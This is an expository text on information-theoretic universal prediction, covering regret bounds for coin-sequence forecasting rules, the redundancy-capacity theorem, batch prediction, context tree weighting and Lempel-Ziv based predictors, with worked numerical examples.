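An investor who spreads money evenly over all rebalanced portfolios of two assets ends with at least $1/(n+1)$ of the wealth of the best one after $n$ days. Orabona's proof shows that the worst markets for the investor, relative to the best rebalanced portfolio, are those in which all assets but one become worthless each day. In these markets, the universal portfolio bets according to Laplace's rule. For 100 days the bound is a factor of 101, and its base-2 logarithm is 6.66, the same regret in bits found earlier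 for 100 coin tosses.

In other markets, the universal portfolio can do much better than its guaranteed minimum. In the example with cash and the volatile asset, the best rebalanced portfolio turns \$1 into \$3.25 over 20 days. The universal portfolio turns it into \$2.34, although the bound guarantees only \$0.15.

Over ten years, or about 2,520 trading days, the guaranteed share is 1/2,521. If the investor gives more weight to portfolios concentrated in one asset, it improves to about 1/89. The regret per day goes to zero in both cases, but a factor of 89 could easily exceed the best portfolio's total growth over the decade. The worst-case guarantee therefore has limited practical value to an investor.

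Cover's method is also hard to compute with many assets, because the investor has to average over all portfolios every day. Orabona describes a method that needs less computation, the online Newton step, which replaces past losses with quadratic approximations. Exponential concavity makes these approximations accurate enough that regret still grows only logarithmically with time. Unlike Cover's method, the online Newton step has this guarantee only if the daily price factors stay between fixed positive limits.

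## How much does it cost not to know the source?

A mixture of $N$ experts has a regret of at most $\log_2 N$ bits. This bound is infinite for a coin of unknown bias, because there are infinitely many possible biases. But Laplace's rule never has a regret above 6.66 bits on 100 tosses. The regret is finite because 100 tosses are too few to distinguish a bias of 0.7 from a bias of 0.7001, so the forecaster only has to cover as many biases as can be distinguished from the data. If it takes $k$ numbers to specify a source in the class, not knowing them adds about $(k/2)\log_2 n$ bits to the loss over $n$ symbols, and no predictor does much better on more than a small part of the class.

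### Three rules for a coin

Let $\theta$ be the probability that a coin-like source produces a 1, independently at each step. Under this source, a sequence of $n$ symbols with $h$ ones has probability $\theta^h(1-\theta)^{n-h}$. A forecaster who mixes all these sources with equal weight, known as a uniform prior, gives the sequence probability

$$\int_0^1 \theta^h(1-\theta)^{n-h}\,d\theta=\frac{h!\,(n-h)!}{(n+1)!}=\frac{1}{(n+1)\binom nh}.$$

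Dividing the probability of a sequence of $t+1$ symbols by that of its first $t$ symbols gives a forecast of $(h+1)/(t+2)$ for a 1, where $h$ is the number of ones among the first $t$ symbols. This is Laplace's rule. The formula also shows that the rule gives each possible number of ones, from 0 to $n$, a total probability of $1/(n+1)$, split equally among all sequences with that number of ones. The all-zeros sequence gets the full $1/(n+1)$, since no other sequence has zero ones.

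Rafail Krichevsky and Victor Trofimov studied a rule that adds one half to each count instead of one, so that the forecast for a 1 is $(h+\tfrac12)/(t+1)$. This is also a mixture, with weights

$$w(\theta)=\frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}},$$

which favour sources that nearly always produce the same symbol. For a rule that adds any positive constant $\beta$ to both counts, Schürmann gives the probability of the whole sequence in closed form:

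$$Q(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\frac{\Gamma(2\beta)}{\Gamma(n+2\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(h+\beta)\,\Gamma(n-h+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)^2}.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, with $\Gamma(j+1)=j!$ for whole numbers $j$.

Yuri Shtarkov took a different approach in 1987 and started from the regret. Let $M(x)$ be the highest probability that any source in the class gives to the sequence $x$. A forecaster would have no regret if she could give every sequence the probability $M(x)$, but these numbers add up to more than one. For a single toss, one source is certain of 0 and another is certain of 1, so the sum is 2. Shtarkov's rule divides by the sum:

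$$Q^*(x)=\frac{M(x)}{S},\qquad S=\sum_x M(x).$$

This is normalised maximum likelihood. Its regret is $\log_2(M(x)/Q^*(x))=\log_2 S$ on every sequence. Roos (2014), in *Information-Theoretic Modeling*, gives a short proof that it is the unique minimax rule, meaning that every other rule has a larger worst-case regret. The probabilities under any other assignment $Q$ also add up to one, so $Q$ must give some sequence less probability than $Q^*$ does, and its regret on that sequence is above $\log_2 S$.

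*Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* (2026) uses the same argument for a finite class of logical theories, where $\log_2 S$ is at most $\log_2 N$.

For the coin-like sources, the best $\theta$ in hindsight is the observed frequency $h/n$, so

$$S=\sum_{h=0}^{n}\binom nh\Big(\frac hn\Big)^h\Big(1-\frac hn\Big)^{n-h}.$$

The sum is 4.66 for ten tosses, which makes the regret 2.22 bits. For 100 tosses it is 13.21, and the regret is 3.72 bits.

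### Ten tosses

The table shows the total loss in bits on ten tosses. This loss depends only on the number of ones, and swapping ones and zeros doesn't change it.

| Number of ones | Best fixed probability | Laplace | Krichevsky-Trofimov | Normalised maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.46 | 2.50 | 2.22 |
| 1 | 4.69 | 6.78 | 6.75 | 6.91 |
| 5 | 10 | 11.44 | 12.02 | 12.22 |
| 8 | 7.22 | 8.95 | 9.26 | 9.44 |

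Normalised maximum likelihood has the best worst-case guarantee, but Laplace's rule has a lower loss on all of the 1,024 sequences except the two constant ones. Each rule's probabilities must add up to 1 over all the sequences. Normalised maximum likelihood assigns 43% of the total to the two constant sequences, while the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule assigns them 35% and Laplace's rule 18%, which leaves more for the other 1,022.

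The better choice therefore depends on how often the data are constant or nearly constant. In English text, "q" is almost always followed by "u", and a compressor that keeps separate counts for each preceding letter handles many nearly constant sequences like this. Such sequences are rare in tosses of an ordinary coin.

The gap on constant sequences widens with length. Over 100 tosses that all come up zero, Laplace's rule has a regret of 6.66 bits, compared with 4.15 for the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule and 3.72 for normalised maximum likelihood. In general, adding $\beta$ to each count gives a regret of about $\beta\log_2 n$ bits on a constant sequence and, for any $\beta$, about $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ bits on a well-mixed one. The worst case therefore grows faster when $\beta$ is above one half, while a smaller $\beta$ reduces regret on constant sequences but adds a fixed number of bits on balanced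 ones.

Normalised maximum likelihood also has a practical drawback. It is minimax only for a fixed sequence length, which the forecaster has to know at the start, as Watanabe, Roos and Myllymäki (2013) point out in *Achievability of Asymptotic Minimax Regret in Online and Batch Prediction*. After a single 1, for example, its forecast for another 1 is 0.80 if the sequence has two symbols and 0.78 if it has ten. The forecaster has to sum over all possible continuations to compute such a forecast. The Krichevsky-Trofimov rule needs only two counters and gives 0.75 in both cases.

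### Half a logarithm for each parameter

Roos uses a two-part code to explain the extra code length in the general case. The coder first writes down a parameter value, rounded to some precision, and then encodes the data with that value. Greater precision lengthens the first part and shortens the second, but beyond a certain point the second part hardly gets any shorter. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the frequency of heads typically differs from 1/2 by about 0.005, so the data can't determine the coin's bias more precisely than that.

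In general $n$ symbols determine a parameter to within about $1/\sqrt n$. There are then about $\sqrt n$ values worth distinguishing, and it takes $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ bits to name one. With $k$ parameters, there are about $n^{k/2}$ combinations, so the cost is

$$\frac k2\log_2 n$$

bits, plus a term that does not grow with $n$. A mixture over the same rounded values does at least as well.

Jorma Rissanen proved in 1984 that this cost is nearly unavoidable. For a smooth class with $k$ parameters, any predictor and any $\varepsilon>0$, the redundancy is at least

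$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac k2\log_2 n$$

for all parameter values outside a set whose volume goes to zero as $n$ grows. The theorem has to allow for exceptions, such as a fair coin when the forecaster always gives heads probability 1/2.

Simple rules reach this rate. Schürmann's analysis shows that when all $m$ letters of an alphabet have positive probability, adding any positive constant to each letter's count gives a redundancy of $\frac{m-1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits plus a bounded term. The factor $m-1$ is the number of free probabilities, since the $m$ probabilities must add up to one.

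### The constant term

Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron worked out the bounded term in the early 1990s. For a mixture with prior density $w$ and a source $\theta$ in the interior of the parameter range, the redundancy in bits is

$$\frac k2\log_2\frac{n}{2\pi e}+\frac12\log_2\det I(\theta)+\log_2\frac1{w(\theta)}+o(1),$$

where $o(1)$ is an error that goes to zero. $I(\theta)$ is the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the data respond to a small change in the parameters. For a coin it is $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$, which is large near 0 and 1. It takes fewer tosses to tell a bias of 0.01 from 0.02 than to tell 0.50 from 0.51.

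The last term is larger when the forecaster gave less weight to sources near the true one. The redundancy is the same for every source if $w$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\det I(\theta)}$, because the last two terms then add up to a constant. This choice of $w$ is called Jeffreys' prior, after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, and for a coin it gives exactly the weights of the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule. Over 100 tosses, that rule has a redundancy of about 2.9 bits on both a fair coin and a 0.9 coin, while Laplace's rule has about 2.3 bits on the fair coin and 3.0 on the 0.9 coin.

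For regret, Xie and Barron (2000), in *Asymptotic minimax regret for data compression, gambling, and prediction*, looked for the best constant that any predictor can achieve. For independent symbols from a finite alphabet, the minimax regret is

$$\frac k2\log_2\frac{n}{2\pi}+\log_2\int\sqrt{\det I(\theta)}\,d\theta+o(1).$$

For a coin, the integral is $\pi$ and the formula gives 3.65 bits for 100 tosses, close to the exact 3.72. The constant matters more when there are many parameters. For a file of a million bytes with unknown byte frequencies, $k$ is 255 and $(k/2)\log_2 n$ is 2,541 bits, but the full formula gives about 1,705.

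The regret formula has $2\pi$ where the redundancy formula has $2\pi e$ because regret compares the forecaster with the parameters that fit the data best in hindsight, rather than with the true ones. The best-fitting parameters give a lower log loss than the true ones, by an average of $\tfrac12\log_2 e$, or about 0.72 bits, for each parameter.

Jeffreys' prior does not quite achieve the minimax regret. The derivation relies on the probability of the data, as a function of $\theta$, having a bell-shaped peak around the best value. For an all-zeros sequence, this function is $(1-\theta)^n$, which is highest at $\theta=0$ and falls away on one side only. The mixture's loss is therefore about half a bit higher than the derivation predicts. On constant sequences, the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule has a regret of about $\tfrac12\log_2(\pi n)$, against a minimax value of about $\tfrac12\log_2(\pi n/2)$,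 and this half-bit gap remains as $n$ grows. For an alphabet of $m$ letters, the gap is $(m-1)/2$ bits on a sequence that uses only one letter, or 127.5 bits for bytes.

Xie and Barron's remedy gives slightly more weight to sources near the boundary. *Minimax Rényi Redundancy* (2017) uses such a prior, with small extra masses near the ends of the range, to prove a similar result for a family of measures that lie between redundancy and worst-case regret. *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures* (2024) extends the remedy to other smooth one-parameter families. The remedy saves only half a bit per parameter, which is little for the effort, and many compressors simply use the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule.

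### Redundancy as the capacity of a channel

The results so far rely on smooth parameters, but a more general theorem from communication theory covers any class of sources. Suppose a sender can transmit the value of $\theta$ only by letting the source $P_\theta$ produce $n$ symbols, $X^n$, from which a receiver tries to work out $\theta$. If the sender draws $\theta$ from a prior $w$, the symbols carry $I_w(\theta;X^n)$ bits of information about it, where $I_w$ is the mutual information. The capacity of this channel is the largest value of $I_w(\theta;X^n)$ over all priors.

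The redundancy-capacity theorem equates this with the smallest worst-case redundancy:

$$\min_Q\max_\theta D(P_\theta\,\|\,Q)=\max_w I_w(\theta;X^n).$$

Robert Gallager proved it first, and Boris Ryabko, as well as Davisson and Alberto Leon-Garcia, found it independently. The proof starts from an identity for the average redundancy under a prior $w$. If $P_w$ is the mixture with weights $w$, then for every $Q$,

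$$\int w(\theta)\,D(P_\theta\,\|\,Q)\,d\theta=I_w(\theta;X^n)+D(P_w\,\|\,Q).$$

The last term is zero when $Q=P_w$ and positive otherwise, so the mixture has the lowest average redundancy, which equals the mutual information. A predictor's worst-case redundancy is at least as high as any average of its redundancy, so it cannot be below the capacity.

The other direction uses the mixture whose prior $w^*$ achieves the capacity. If some source had a redundancy above the capacity under this mixture, moving a little weight to that source would increase the mutual information, which is impossible because $w^*$ maximises it. The mixture's redundancy is therefore at most the capacity for every source in the class.

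A forecaster who does not know the source thus incurs an extra loss equal to the information the data reveal about it. Merhav and Feder illustrate this with two sources, one that produces only zeros and one that produces only ones. The divergence between them is infinite, so a forecaster who assumes the wrong one suffers infinite loss. But their equal mixture gives the first symbol probability 1/2 and every later symbol probability 1, so its total loss is one bit, however long the sequence. The capacity is also one bit, since the first symbol reveals which source is at work.

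Capacity depends on how many sources can be distinguished from the data, not on how different they are. Two coins with biases of 0.50 and 0.51 are almost indistinguishable after ten tosses, and the capacity of that pair is less than a thousandth of a bit. The minimax regret has a similar interpretation. Merhav and Feder note that for $N$ sources, Shtarkov's sum $S$ is $N$ times the probability that an ideal observer correctly guesses which source produced the data, when all are equally likely beforehand. For one toss of either a fair coin or one with bias 0.9, the observer guesses correctly with probability 0.7, so $S$ is 1.4 and the minimax regret is 0.49 bits.

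The theorem is less useful for constructing a predictor. The best prior rarely has a formula, it changes with $n$, and for a finite alphabet it puts all its weight on finitely many sources. For a single coin toss, it gives weight 1/2 to a coin that always lands heads and 1/2 to one that always lands tails. Jeffreys' prior is a practical substitute because it does not depend on $n$, and in smooth classes its gap from the capacity vanishes as $n$ grows.

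### A bound for most sources

Merhav and Feder (1995), in *A strong version of the redundancy-capacity theorem of universal coding*, proved that the worst-case bound nearly holds for most sources, not only for rare exceptions. Let $C$ be the capacity in bits. For any predictor and any $c>0$, the redundancy is at least $C-c$ for all sources except a set whose total weight under the capacity-achieving prior is less than $e\,2^{-c}$. With $c=10$, the exceptions have a total weight of less than 0.3%. The theorem is useful only when $C$ is well above $c$, as it is for long sequences or rich classes.

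In a later paper, Feder and Merhav (1998), in *Hierarchical Universal Coding*, extended the result to every prior and found a proof of a few lines. Let $Q$ be any predictor, and let

$$G(\theta)=D(P_\theta\,\|\,P_w)-D(P_\theta\,\|\,Q)$$

be the expected number of bits that $Q$ saves over the mixture $P_w$ on source $\theta$. This is the average of $\log_2(Q(x)/P_w(x))$ under $P_\theta$. Since $2^u$ is a convex function of $u$,

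$$\int w(\theta)\,2^{G(\theta)}\,d\theta\;\le\;\int w(\theta)\sum_x P_\theta(x)\frac{Q(x)}{P_w(x)}\,d\theta\;=\;\sum_x Q(x)\;\le\;1.$$

If $Q$ saves $c$ bits or more on sources with total weight $v$, the left side is at least $v\,2^c$, so $v$ is at most $2^{-c}$. This resembles the earlier argument about codes, where the chance of beating the ideal code length by $k$ bits was at most $2^{-k}$.

For example, a predictor that always gives heads a probability of 1/2 saves at least 2 bits over Laplace's rule on 100 tosses if the coin's true bias is between about 0.47 and 0.53. That range covers 6% of all biases. Another predictor could save 2 bits on a different or somewhat larger set of biases, but by the theorem never on more than 25% of them.

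Rissanen's bound is the special case for smooth classes, where the capacity is about $(k/2)\log_2 n$. His theorem applies in the limit of long sequences. *Results on the Redundancy of Universal Compression for Finite-Length Sequences* (Beirami and Fekri, 2011) derives a version for a given length. It bounds the probability that a code's redundancy falls below $(1-\varepsilon)(k/2)\log_2 n$ when the source is drawn from Jeffreys' prior.

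### Training first and testing later

So far we have counted the forecaster's loss from the first symbol on, while she is still learning about the source. Often she can study earlier data first, and only the loss on her later forecasts counts. Language models, for instance, learn from a large collection of text before anyone measures their loss on new text.

In *The Conditional Regret-Capacity Theorem for Batch Universal Prediction*, Bondaschi and Gastpar (2025) study a forecaster who sees $n$ training sequences of $\ell$ symbols each and then predicts one test sequence of the same length. All the sequences come independently from the same unknown source. The batch regret is the forecaster's expected extra loss on the test sequence, compared with that of a forecaster who knows the source.

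For a coin, the earlier results suggest the answer. Learning the bias costs about $\tfrac12\ln t$ nats over $t$ tosses. The training data contain $n\ell$ tosses, and the test sequence brings the total to $(n+1)\ell$, so the test sequence should cost

$$\tfrac12\ln\big((n+1)\ell\big)-\tfrac12\ln(n\ell)=\tfrac12\ln\Big(1+\frac1n\Big)$$

nats. The length $\ell$ cancels. One training sequence reduces the cost to half a bit, and 1,000 of them reduce it to about 0.0007 bits. Without training, a test sequence of 1,000 tosses costs about 4.6 bits under the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule.

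Bondaschi and Gastpar proved that no predictor can do better than this in the worst case, apart from a small error. They used a conditional form of the redundancy-capacity theorem. The minimax batch regret is the largest possible value, over all priors, of

$$I_w(\theta;Y\mid X_1,\dots,X_n),$$

the information that the test sequence $Y$ adds about $\theta$ once the training sequences $X_1,\dots,X_n$ are available. The best predictor is again a mixture, with the optimal prior updated on the training data. Any prior gives a lower bound on the regret, and the uniform prior is enough to obtain $\tfrac12\ln(1+1/n)$.

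In a second paper, *Batch Universal Prediction via Conditional Additive Smoothing*, Bondaschi and Gastpar (2026) sharpened the error term in this bound and asked how close the simple counting rules come to it. Their forecaster counts the ones and zeros in the training data and in the test sequence so far, then adds $\beta$ to each count as before. If the bias is not close to 0 or 1, every positive $\beta$ achieves the optimal regret of $\tfrac12\ln(1+1/n)$. If the coin always lands the same way, the regret is $\beta\ln(1+1/n)$, so a small $\beta$ is better.

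A small $\beta$ does worst on coins that produce only a few ones in the entire training set. The number of ones then varies a lot by chance, and a forecaster who saw none may give the next 1 far too little probability. The best compromise for large $n$ is $\beta\approx0.5092$, which Krichevsky had already found for predicting a single next symbol. The worst-case regret is then about $0.509/n$ nats, less than 2% above the optimal $1/(2n)$. No rule that adds a fixed constant can close this gap, but a rule by Dietrich Braess and Thomas Sauer does.

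The same paper covers binary Markov sources, where the probability of a 1 depends on the previous symbol, so there are two unknown probabilities. If both are bounded away from 0 and 1, the minimax batch regret is about $1/n$ nats when $n$ and $\ell$ are large, so each parameter again adds $1/(2n)$. The first symbol of each sequence has no predecessor. If its probability is a separate unknown, the regret rises to $3/(2n)$, because only $n$ of the training symbols give information about it.

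All these rates assume that the training and test data come from the same source. Bondaschi and Gastpar showed that if both can be arbitrary, the minimax regret is the same as with no training data, because the test sequence need not resemble the training data.

A theory of training that assumes no source therefore needs another measure of success. *Misspecified Universal Learning* (2026) reviews one approach, which applies Shtarkov's normalisation only to the next symbol after the training data. Fogel and Feder show that such predictors can fail to learn some simple classes that a forecaster can learn from random data. They propose leave-one-out regret instead. The forecaster removes one symbol from a sequence of $N$, predicts it from the other $N-1$, and repeats this for every position. Her regret is her average loss minus the average loss of the best member of the class on the same sequence.

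Laplace's rule adds one to each count before computing probabilities. If a binary sequence of length $N$ has $h$ ones and the forecaster removes a 1, she sees $h-1$ ones among the remaining $N-1$ symbols and gives the missing symbol probability $h/(N+1)$. The best fixed forecast gives it $h/N$, which is larger by a factor of $(N+1)/N$. The factor is the same when she removes a 0, so her regret is exactly $\ln(1+1/N)$ on every sequence. With $m$ letters, the regret is $\ln(1+(m-1)/N)$, or about $(m-1)/N$ nats.

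Fogel and Feder proved that no rule can improve on $(m-1)/N$ except in lower-order terms, and that the optimal rule must have the same regret on every sequence. To prove the lower bound, they considered sequences that are almost constant. To reduce her loss on the all-zeros sequence, the forecaster has to give a 0 more probability after seeing only zeros. This leaves less probability for a 1, which raises her loss on the sequence with a single 1. The argument continues in the same way for sequences with more ones.

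The rate is twice the $(m-1)/(2N)$ that a forecaster can achieve when a source in the class generates the data. It is higher because the benchmark is stricter: the best class member in hindsight is chosen using the symbol that the forecaster must predict. The best constant to add to each count also changes. Adding one half, which is nearly optimal for random data, gives a regret of about $1.19/N$ on a binary sequence with a single 1.

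Fogel and Feder also consider data in which each outcome comes with a description, such as a patient's test results. Each member of the class uses the descriptions to sort the examples into two groups and gives every example in a group the same forecast. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension $d$ measures the richness of such a class and is the largest number of examples that its members can divide into two groups in every possible way. Under mild conditions, the minimax leave-one-out regret is at most about $(d\ln N)/N$ nats, and for every $d$ there is a class where no predictor can do better to leading order.

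## Can a predictor be universal when the source's memory is unknown?

In a binary Markov source of order $k$, the probability of a 1 depends on the last $k$ symbols, called the context. There are $2^k$ contexts, each with its own unknown probability. A forecaster who knows $k$ can keep separate counts for each context and apply the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule to each. Ryu puts the redundancy of this method at about $2^k\cdot\tfrac12\log_2 n$ bits for $n$ symbols. For a million symbols, this is about 20 bits for order 1 and 10,200 bits for order 10.

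A forecaster who does not know $k$ can still bring her average loss per symbol toward the source's entropy rate, which is the long-run average loss per symbol of someone who knows the source. This is possible for every Markov source and for a much larger class of sources. But she cannot know in advance how long it will take, because no single rate of convergence covers all of that larger class.

### Why there is no common rate

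For any length $n$, some sources repeat one block of $n$ bits forever, starting at a random point in the block. Each is a Markov source of order at most $n$, because every symbol equals the one $n$ places earlier. Someone who knows the block is unsure only of the starting point, so her expected loss on the first $n$ symbols is at most $\log_2 n$ bits.

The forecaster does not know the block. If we choose it by tossing a fair coin $n$ times, the first $n$ symbols she sees are themselves $n$ fair tosses, and her expected loss is at least $n$ bits. At least one block must therefore give her an expected loss of $n$ bits or more. On that source her redundancy is at least

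$$n-\log_2 n.$$

For $n=1000$ this is 990 bits, or 0.99 bits per symbol. A forecaster who looks for repeats would predict this source almost perfectly after a few thousand symbols, but at that length she would still predict a source with a longer block poorly.

Merhav and Feder call this a total "breakdown". It affects both the class of all finite-order Markov sources and the class of all stationary ergodic sources. A source is stationary if its probabilities do not change over time, and ergodic if the frequency of every pattern in one long sequence settles at that pattern's probability. The repeating sources above have both properties.

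Weak universality, a term from Davisson's 1973 paper, is still possible. A weakly universal predictor's loss per symbol approaches the entropy rate for every source in the class, but at a speed that depends on the source. For any one source and any tolerance, the redundancy per symbol stays within the tolerance beyond some length, but no single length works for all the sources.

### Mixing over orders

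A mixture over all orders is weakly universal. It can give order $k$ the weight $1/((k+1)(k+2))$ and, within each order, use the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule for every context. By the mixture bound, not knowing the order adds at most $\log_2((k+1)(k+2))$ bits. For order 3 this is 4.3 bits, while not knowing the eight probabilities adds about 80 bits over a million symbols.

The same mixture works for stationary sources that are not Markov of any order. Let $H_k$ be the expected loss per symbol of someone who knows the source but sees only the last $k$ symbols. For each fixed $k$, the mixture's extra loss per symbol over the best order-$k$ predictor vanishes, so its long-run loss per symbol is at most $H_k$ for every $k$. As $k$ grows, $H_k$ falls to the entropy rate at a speed that depends on the source.

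Ryabko first achieved this kind of result in 1984 with a two-part code, which encodes an order and then encodes the data with a universal code for that order. Merhav and Feder report that a forecaster who estimates the order as she goes, and predicts as if her estimate were correct, does worse than the mixture on some individual sequences.

### Context tree weighting

A model with all contexts of length $k$ has more parameters than it needs if the length of the source's memory varies. For example, the next symbol may depend only on the last symbol when that symbol is a 1, but on the last two when it is a 0. The source has three contexts, 1, 10 and 00, where the rightmost symbol is the most recent. These contexts are the leaves of a tree in which each branch goes one symbol further into the past.

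Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *Context Tree Switching*, count 26 such trees with contexts of at most three symbols, 677 with at most four, and 458,330 with at most five. Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens (1995), in *The Context-Tree Weighting Method*, found a way to mix over all the trees without listing them.

Their predictor has a node for every context $s$ of at most $D$ symbols. The node records how many zeros, $a_s$, and how many ones, $b_s$, have followed that context. Let $P_{\mathrm{KT}}(a_s,b_s)$ be the Krichevsky-Trofimov probability of those symbols. A node at the maximum depth $D$ has the value $P^s=P_{\mathrm{KT}}(a_s,b_s)$. For every other node,

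$$P^s=\tfrac12\,P_{\mathrm{KT}}(a_s,b_s)+\tfrac12\,P^{0s}P^{1s},$$

where $0s$ and $1s$ are the two contexts that go one symbol further back. The first term treats all the symbols that followed $s$ alike, and the second splits them according to the earlier symbol. The value at the root, which is the empty context, is the probability of the whole sequence.

For example, take $D=1$ and the sequence 0110100, with a 0 just before it.

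| Node | Symbols that followed | Krichevsky-Trofimov probability |
|---|---|---|
| Root | 0110100 | 5/2048 |
| After a 0 | 0110 | 3/128 |
| After a 1 | 100 | 1/16 |

The product of the two children's probabilities is $3/128\times1/16=3/2048$. The root averages this with its own 5/2048 and gets 4/2048, or 1/512, so the loss is 9 bits. A predictor without memory would have lost 8.68 bits, and one that always used the previous symbol would have lost 9.42.

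The predictor computes the probability of a next symbol by dividing the root's value with that symbol added by its current value. The probability of another 0 is 0.539, the weighted average of 0.5625 from the memoryless rule and 0.5 from the rule for symbols after a 0. The current weights are 5/8 and 3/8, in proportion to 5/2048 and 3/2048.

With greater depth, the recursion still computes a mixture. When we multiply it out, each term corresponds to a tree, defined by a choice at each of its nodes above depth $D$ either to stop, which makes the node a leaf, or to split, which adds two children. The term is the product of the Krichevsky-Trofimov probabilities at the tree's leaves, times one half for each choice. A tree $S$ therefore has weight $2^{-\Gamma(S)}$, where $\Gamma(S)$ is the number of its nodes above depth $D$. For example, the tree with leaves 1, 10 and 00 has five nodes, so for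 $D=3$ its weight is 1/32.

The regret bound has one part for the tree and one for its parameters. Let $|S|$ be the number of leaves. For any sequence of $n\ge|S|$ symbols, the predictor's extra loss over the tree $S$ with its best parameters is at most

$$\underbrace{\Gamma(S)}_{\text{tree}}+\underbrace{|S|\left(\tfrac12\log_2\frac{n}{|S|}+1\right)}_{\text{parameters}}$$

bits. The first part comes from the mixture bound. The second uses the fact that the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule adds at most $\tfrac12\log_2 m+1$ bits at a leaf with $m$ symbols. The total over the leaves is largest when they share the data equally.

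For the three-leaf tree, $D=3$ and 10,000 symbols, the two parts of the bound are 5 bits for the tree and 20.6 bits for the parameters. With all eight contexts of length three, the parameter part alone would be 49.2 bits. Willems and colleagues point out that the bound has the same leading term as Rissanen's lower bound. *Universal Estimation of the Fisher Information for Processes with Memory* (2026) uses the same argument to get a bound of order $\log n$ for larger alphabets.

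The tree part of the extra code length depends on the weights. At depth 8, equal weights for all trees would add 150 bits whichever tree was best, even if it was the single node of a memoryless source. The recursion's weights add 1 bit for that node and more for larger trees. If a tree source generates the data, the choice of weights eventually stops mattering, because, as *Context-tree weighting and Bayesian Context Trees* (2022) proves, the updated weight of every wrong tree goes to zero with probability one.

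The method is also fast because each new symbol changes only the $D+1$ nodes whose contexts match the recent past. At depth 5, the predictor updates six nodes to maintain a mixture of 458,330 trees. Veness and colleagues changed the recursion so that a node can switch between its own estimate and its children's partway through the data. Their version takes the same time up to a constant factor, and it consistently improved compression on the Calgary Corpus, a standard set of test files.

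The original method has no guarantee for sources with contexts longer than $D$. Willems later removed this limit. His version approaches the entropy rate of every stationary ergodic source, and its memory use still grows linearly with $n$. *The Exhaustive Peres Transform* (2026) describes a code that selects one tree and transmits it. The code's regret is of order $2^k\log n$ against every Markov source of order $k$ up to the maximum depth. It is also universal for stationary ergodic sources if the depth grows with the data.

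### Lempel-Ziv parsing as a predictor

Ziv and Lempel's 1978 compressor lets the length of the context grow by itself. It cuts the data into phrases, each of which is the shortest string that has not yet appeared as a phrase. Sagan and Weissman (2024), in *A Family of LZ78-based Universal Sequential Probability Assignments*, give the example 01100110011, which becomes

$$0,\;1,\;10,\;01,\;100,\;11.$$

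Every phrase is an earlier phrase, possibly the empty one, followed by one more symbol. The compressor encodes 100 as a pointer to the third phrase, 10, followed by a 0.

The phrases also form a tree, with 100 below 10 and 10 below 1. To turn this tree into a predictor, we list every string that could be the next phrase and give each the same probability. After the six phrases above, there are eight candidates:

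$$00,\;010,\;011,\;101,\;1000,\;1001,\;110,\;111.$$

Five of the tree's eight leaves start with 1, so the forecast for a 1 is 5/8. Three of those five continue with a 0, so if a 1 occurs, the next forecast for a 0 is 3/5. These forecasts are Laplace's rule applied at each node of the tree. At the root, for example, four of the six phrases start with 1, which gives $(4+1)/(6+2)=5/8$. The context for each forecast is the part of the current phrase that the predictor has already seen.

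For binary data there are $c+2$ candidates after $c$ phrases, so the first $c$ phrases together get probability

$$\frac12\cdot\frac13\cdots\frac1{c+1}=\frac1{(c+1)!}.$$

The loss is $\log_2((c+1)!)$, which is close to $c\log_2 c$ for large $c$. In the example, it is 12.3 bits for 11 symbols, more than the 11 bits lost by always predicting 1/2. The method needs long sequences. Because there are only finitely many phrases of any given length, the phrases must keep getting longer, so the predictor uses longer and longer contexts.

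Sagan and Weissman studied a family of such predictors, which replace Laplace's rule at each node with another mixture over fixed probabilities. If the prior density stays above some positive constant, the loss per symbol differs from $(c\log_2 c)/n$ by an amount that goes to zero uniformly over all sequences. Choosing between Laplace's rule and the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule therefore doesn't affect the limit, though it may matter for short files.

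The comparison class consists of finite-state predictors. Such a predictor has $M$ internal states, moves between them by a fixed rule as symbols arrive, and bases its forecast only on the current state. A predictor with enough states can store any finite sequence and predict it with no loss. The benchmark is therefore the lowest loss per symbol that an $M$-state predictor can achieve, taken first as the sequence length $n$ goes to infinity with $M$ fixed, and then as $M$ grows. On every infinite sequence, the Lempel-Ziv predictor's long-run loss per symbol is at most this benchmark.

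Markov predictors give the same benchmark as finite-state predictors. Sagan and Weissman show that the best order-$k$ Markov predictor loses at most $(\log_2 M)/(k+1)$ bits per symbol more than any $M$-state predictor, apart from terms that vanish with $n$. With 1,024 states and order 99, this bound is 0.1 bits per symbol. For a stationary ergodic source, the benchmark equals the entropy rate with probability one, so the Lempel-Ziv predictor is weakly universal for that class.

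Convergence is slow even for simple sources. Ryu's bound on the extra loss against an order-$k$ Markov source grows roughly as $c\,(\log_2(n/c)+k)$. The number of phrases can be as large as order $n/\log n$, which gives an extra loss per symbol of order

$$\frac{\log\log n}{\log n}.$$

Ignoring a constant factor, this is 0.22 after a million symbols and still 0.13 after a trillion. For a coin of unknown bias, the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule's extra loss per symbol is about 0.00001 after a million tosses.

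On some sequences the Lempel-Ziv predictor beats every finite-state predictor. Sagan and Weissman build one in which each phrase repeats the previous phrase and adds one random bit. The first 140 phrases contain 9,870 symbols but only 140 random bits. With Laplace's rule, the Lempel-Ziv predictor loses $\log_2(141!)$, or 808 bits, on these phrases. That is 0.08 bits per symbol, and the average goes to zero as the sequence grows. The best finite-state loss is 1 bit per symbol with probability one, because the repeats eventually lie further back than any fixed memory can reach. The compressor gzip, which searches only a limited distance back, compresses long sequences of this kind poorly.

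### Solomonoff's mixture

Other simple sequences defeat all the predictors above. Write out every binary string in order of length:

$$0,\;1,\;00,\;01,\;10,\;11,\;000,\;001,\dots$$

A program of a few lines can print all binary strings one after another, from shortest to longest. Lempel-Ziv parsing cuts the resulting sequence into exactly these strings. The strings of up to ten symbols make 2,046 phrases and 18,434 symbols, and the Lempel-Ziv predictor's loss on them is 19,569 bits, which is more than one bit per symbol. Predicting each symbol from a fixed number of previous symbols doesn't help in the long run either, because all patterns of a given length become equally common.

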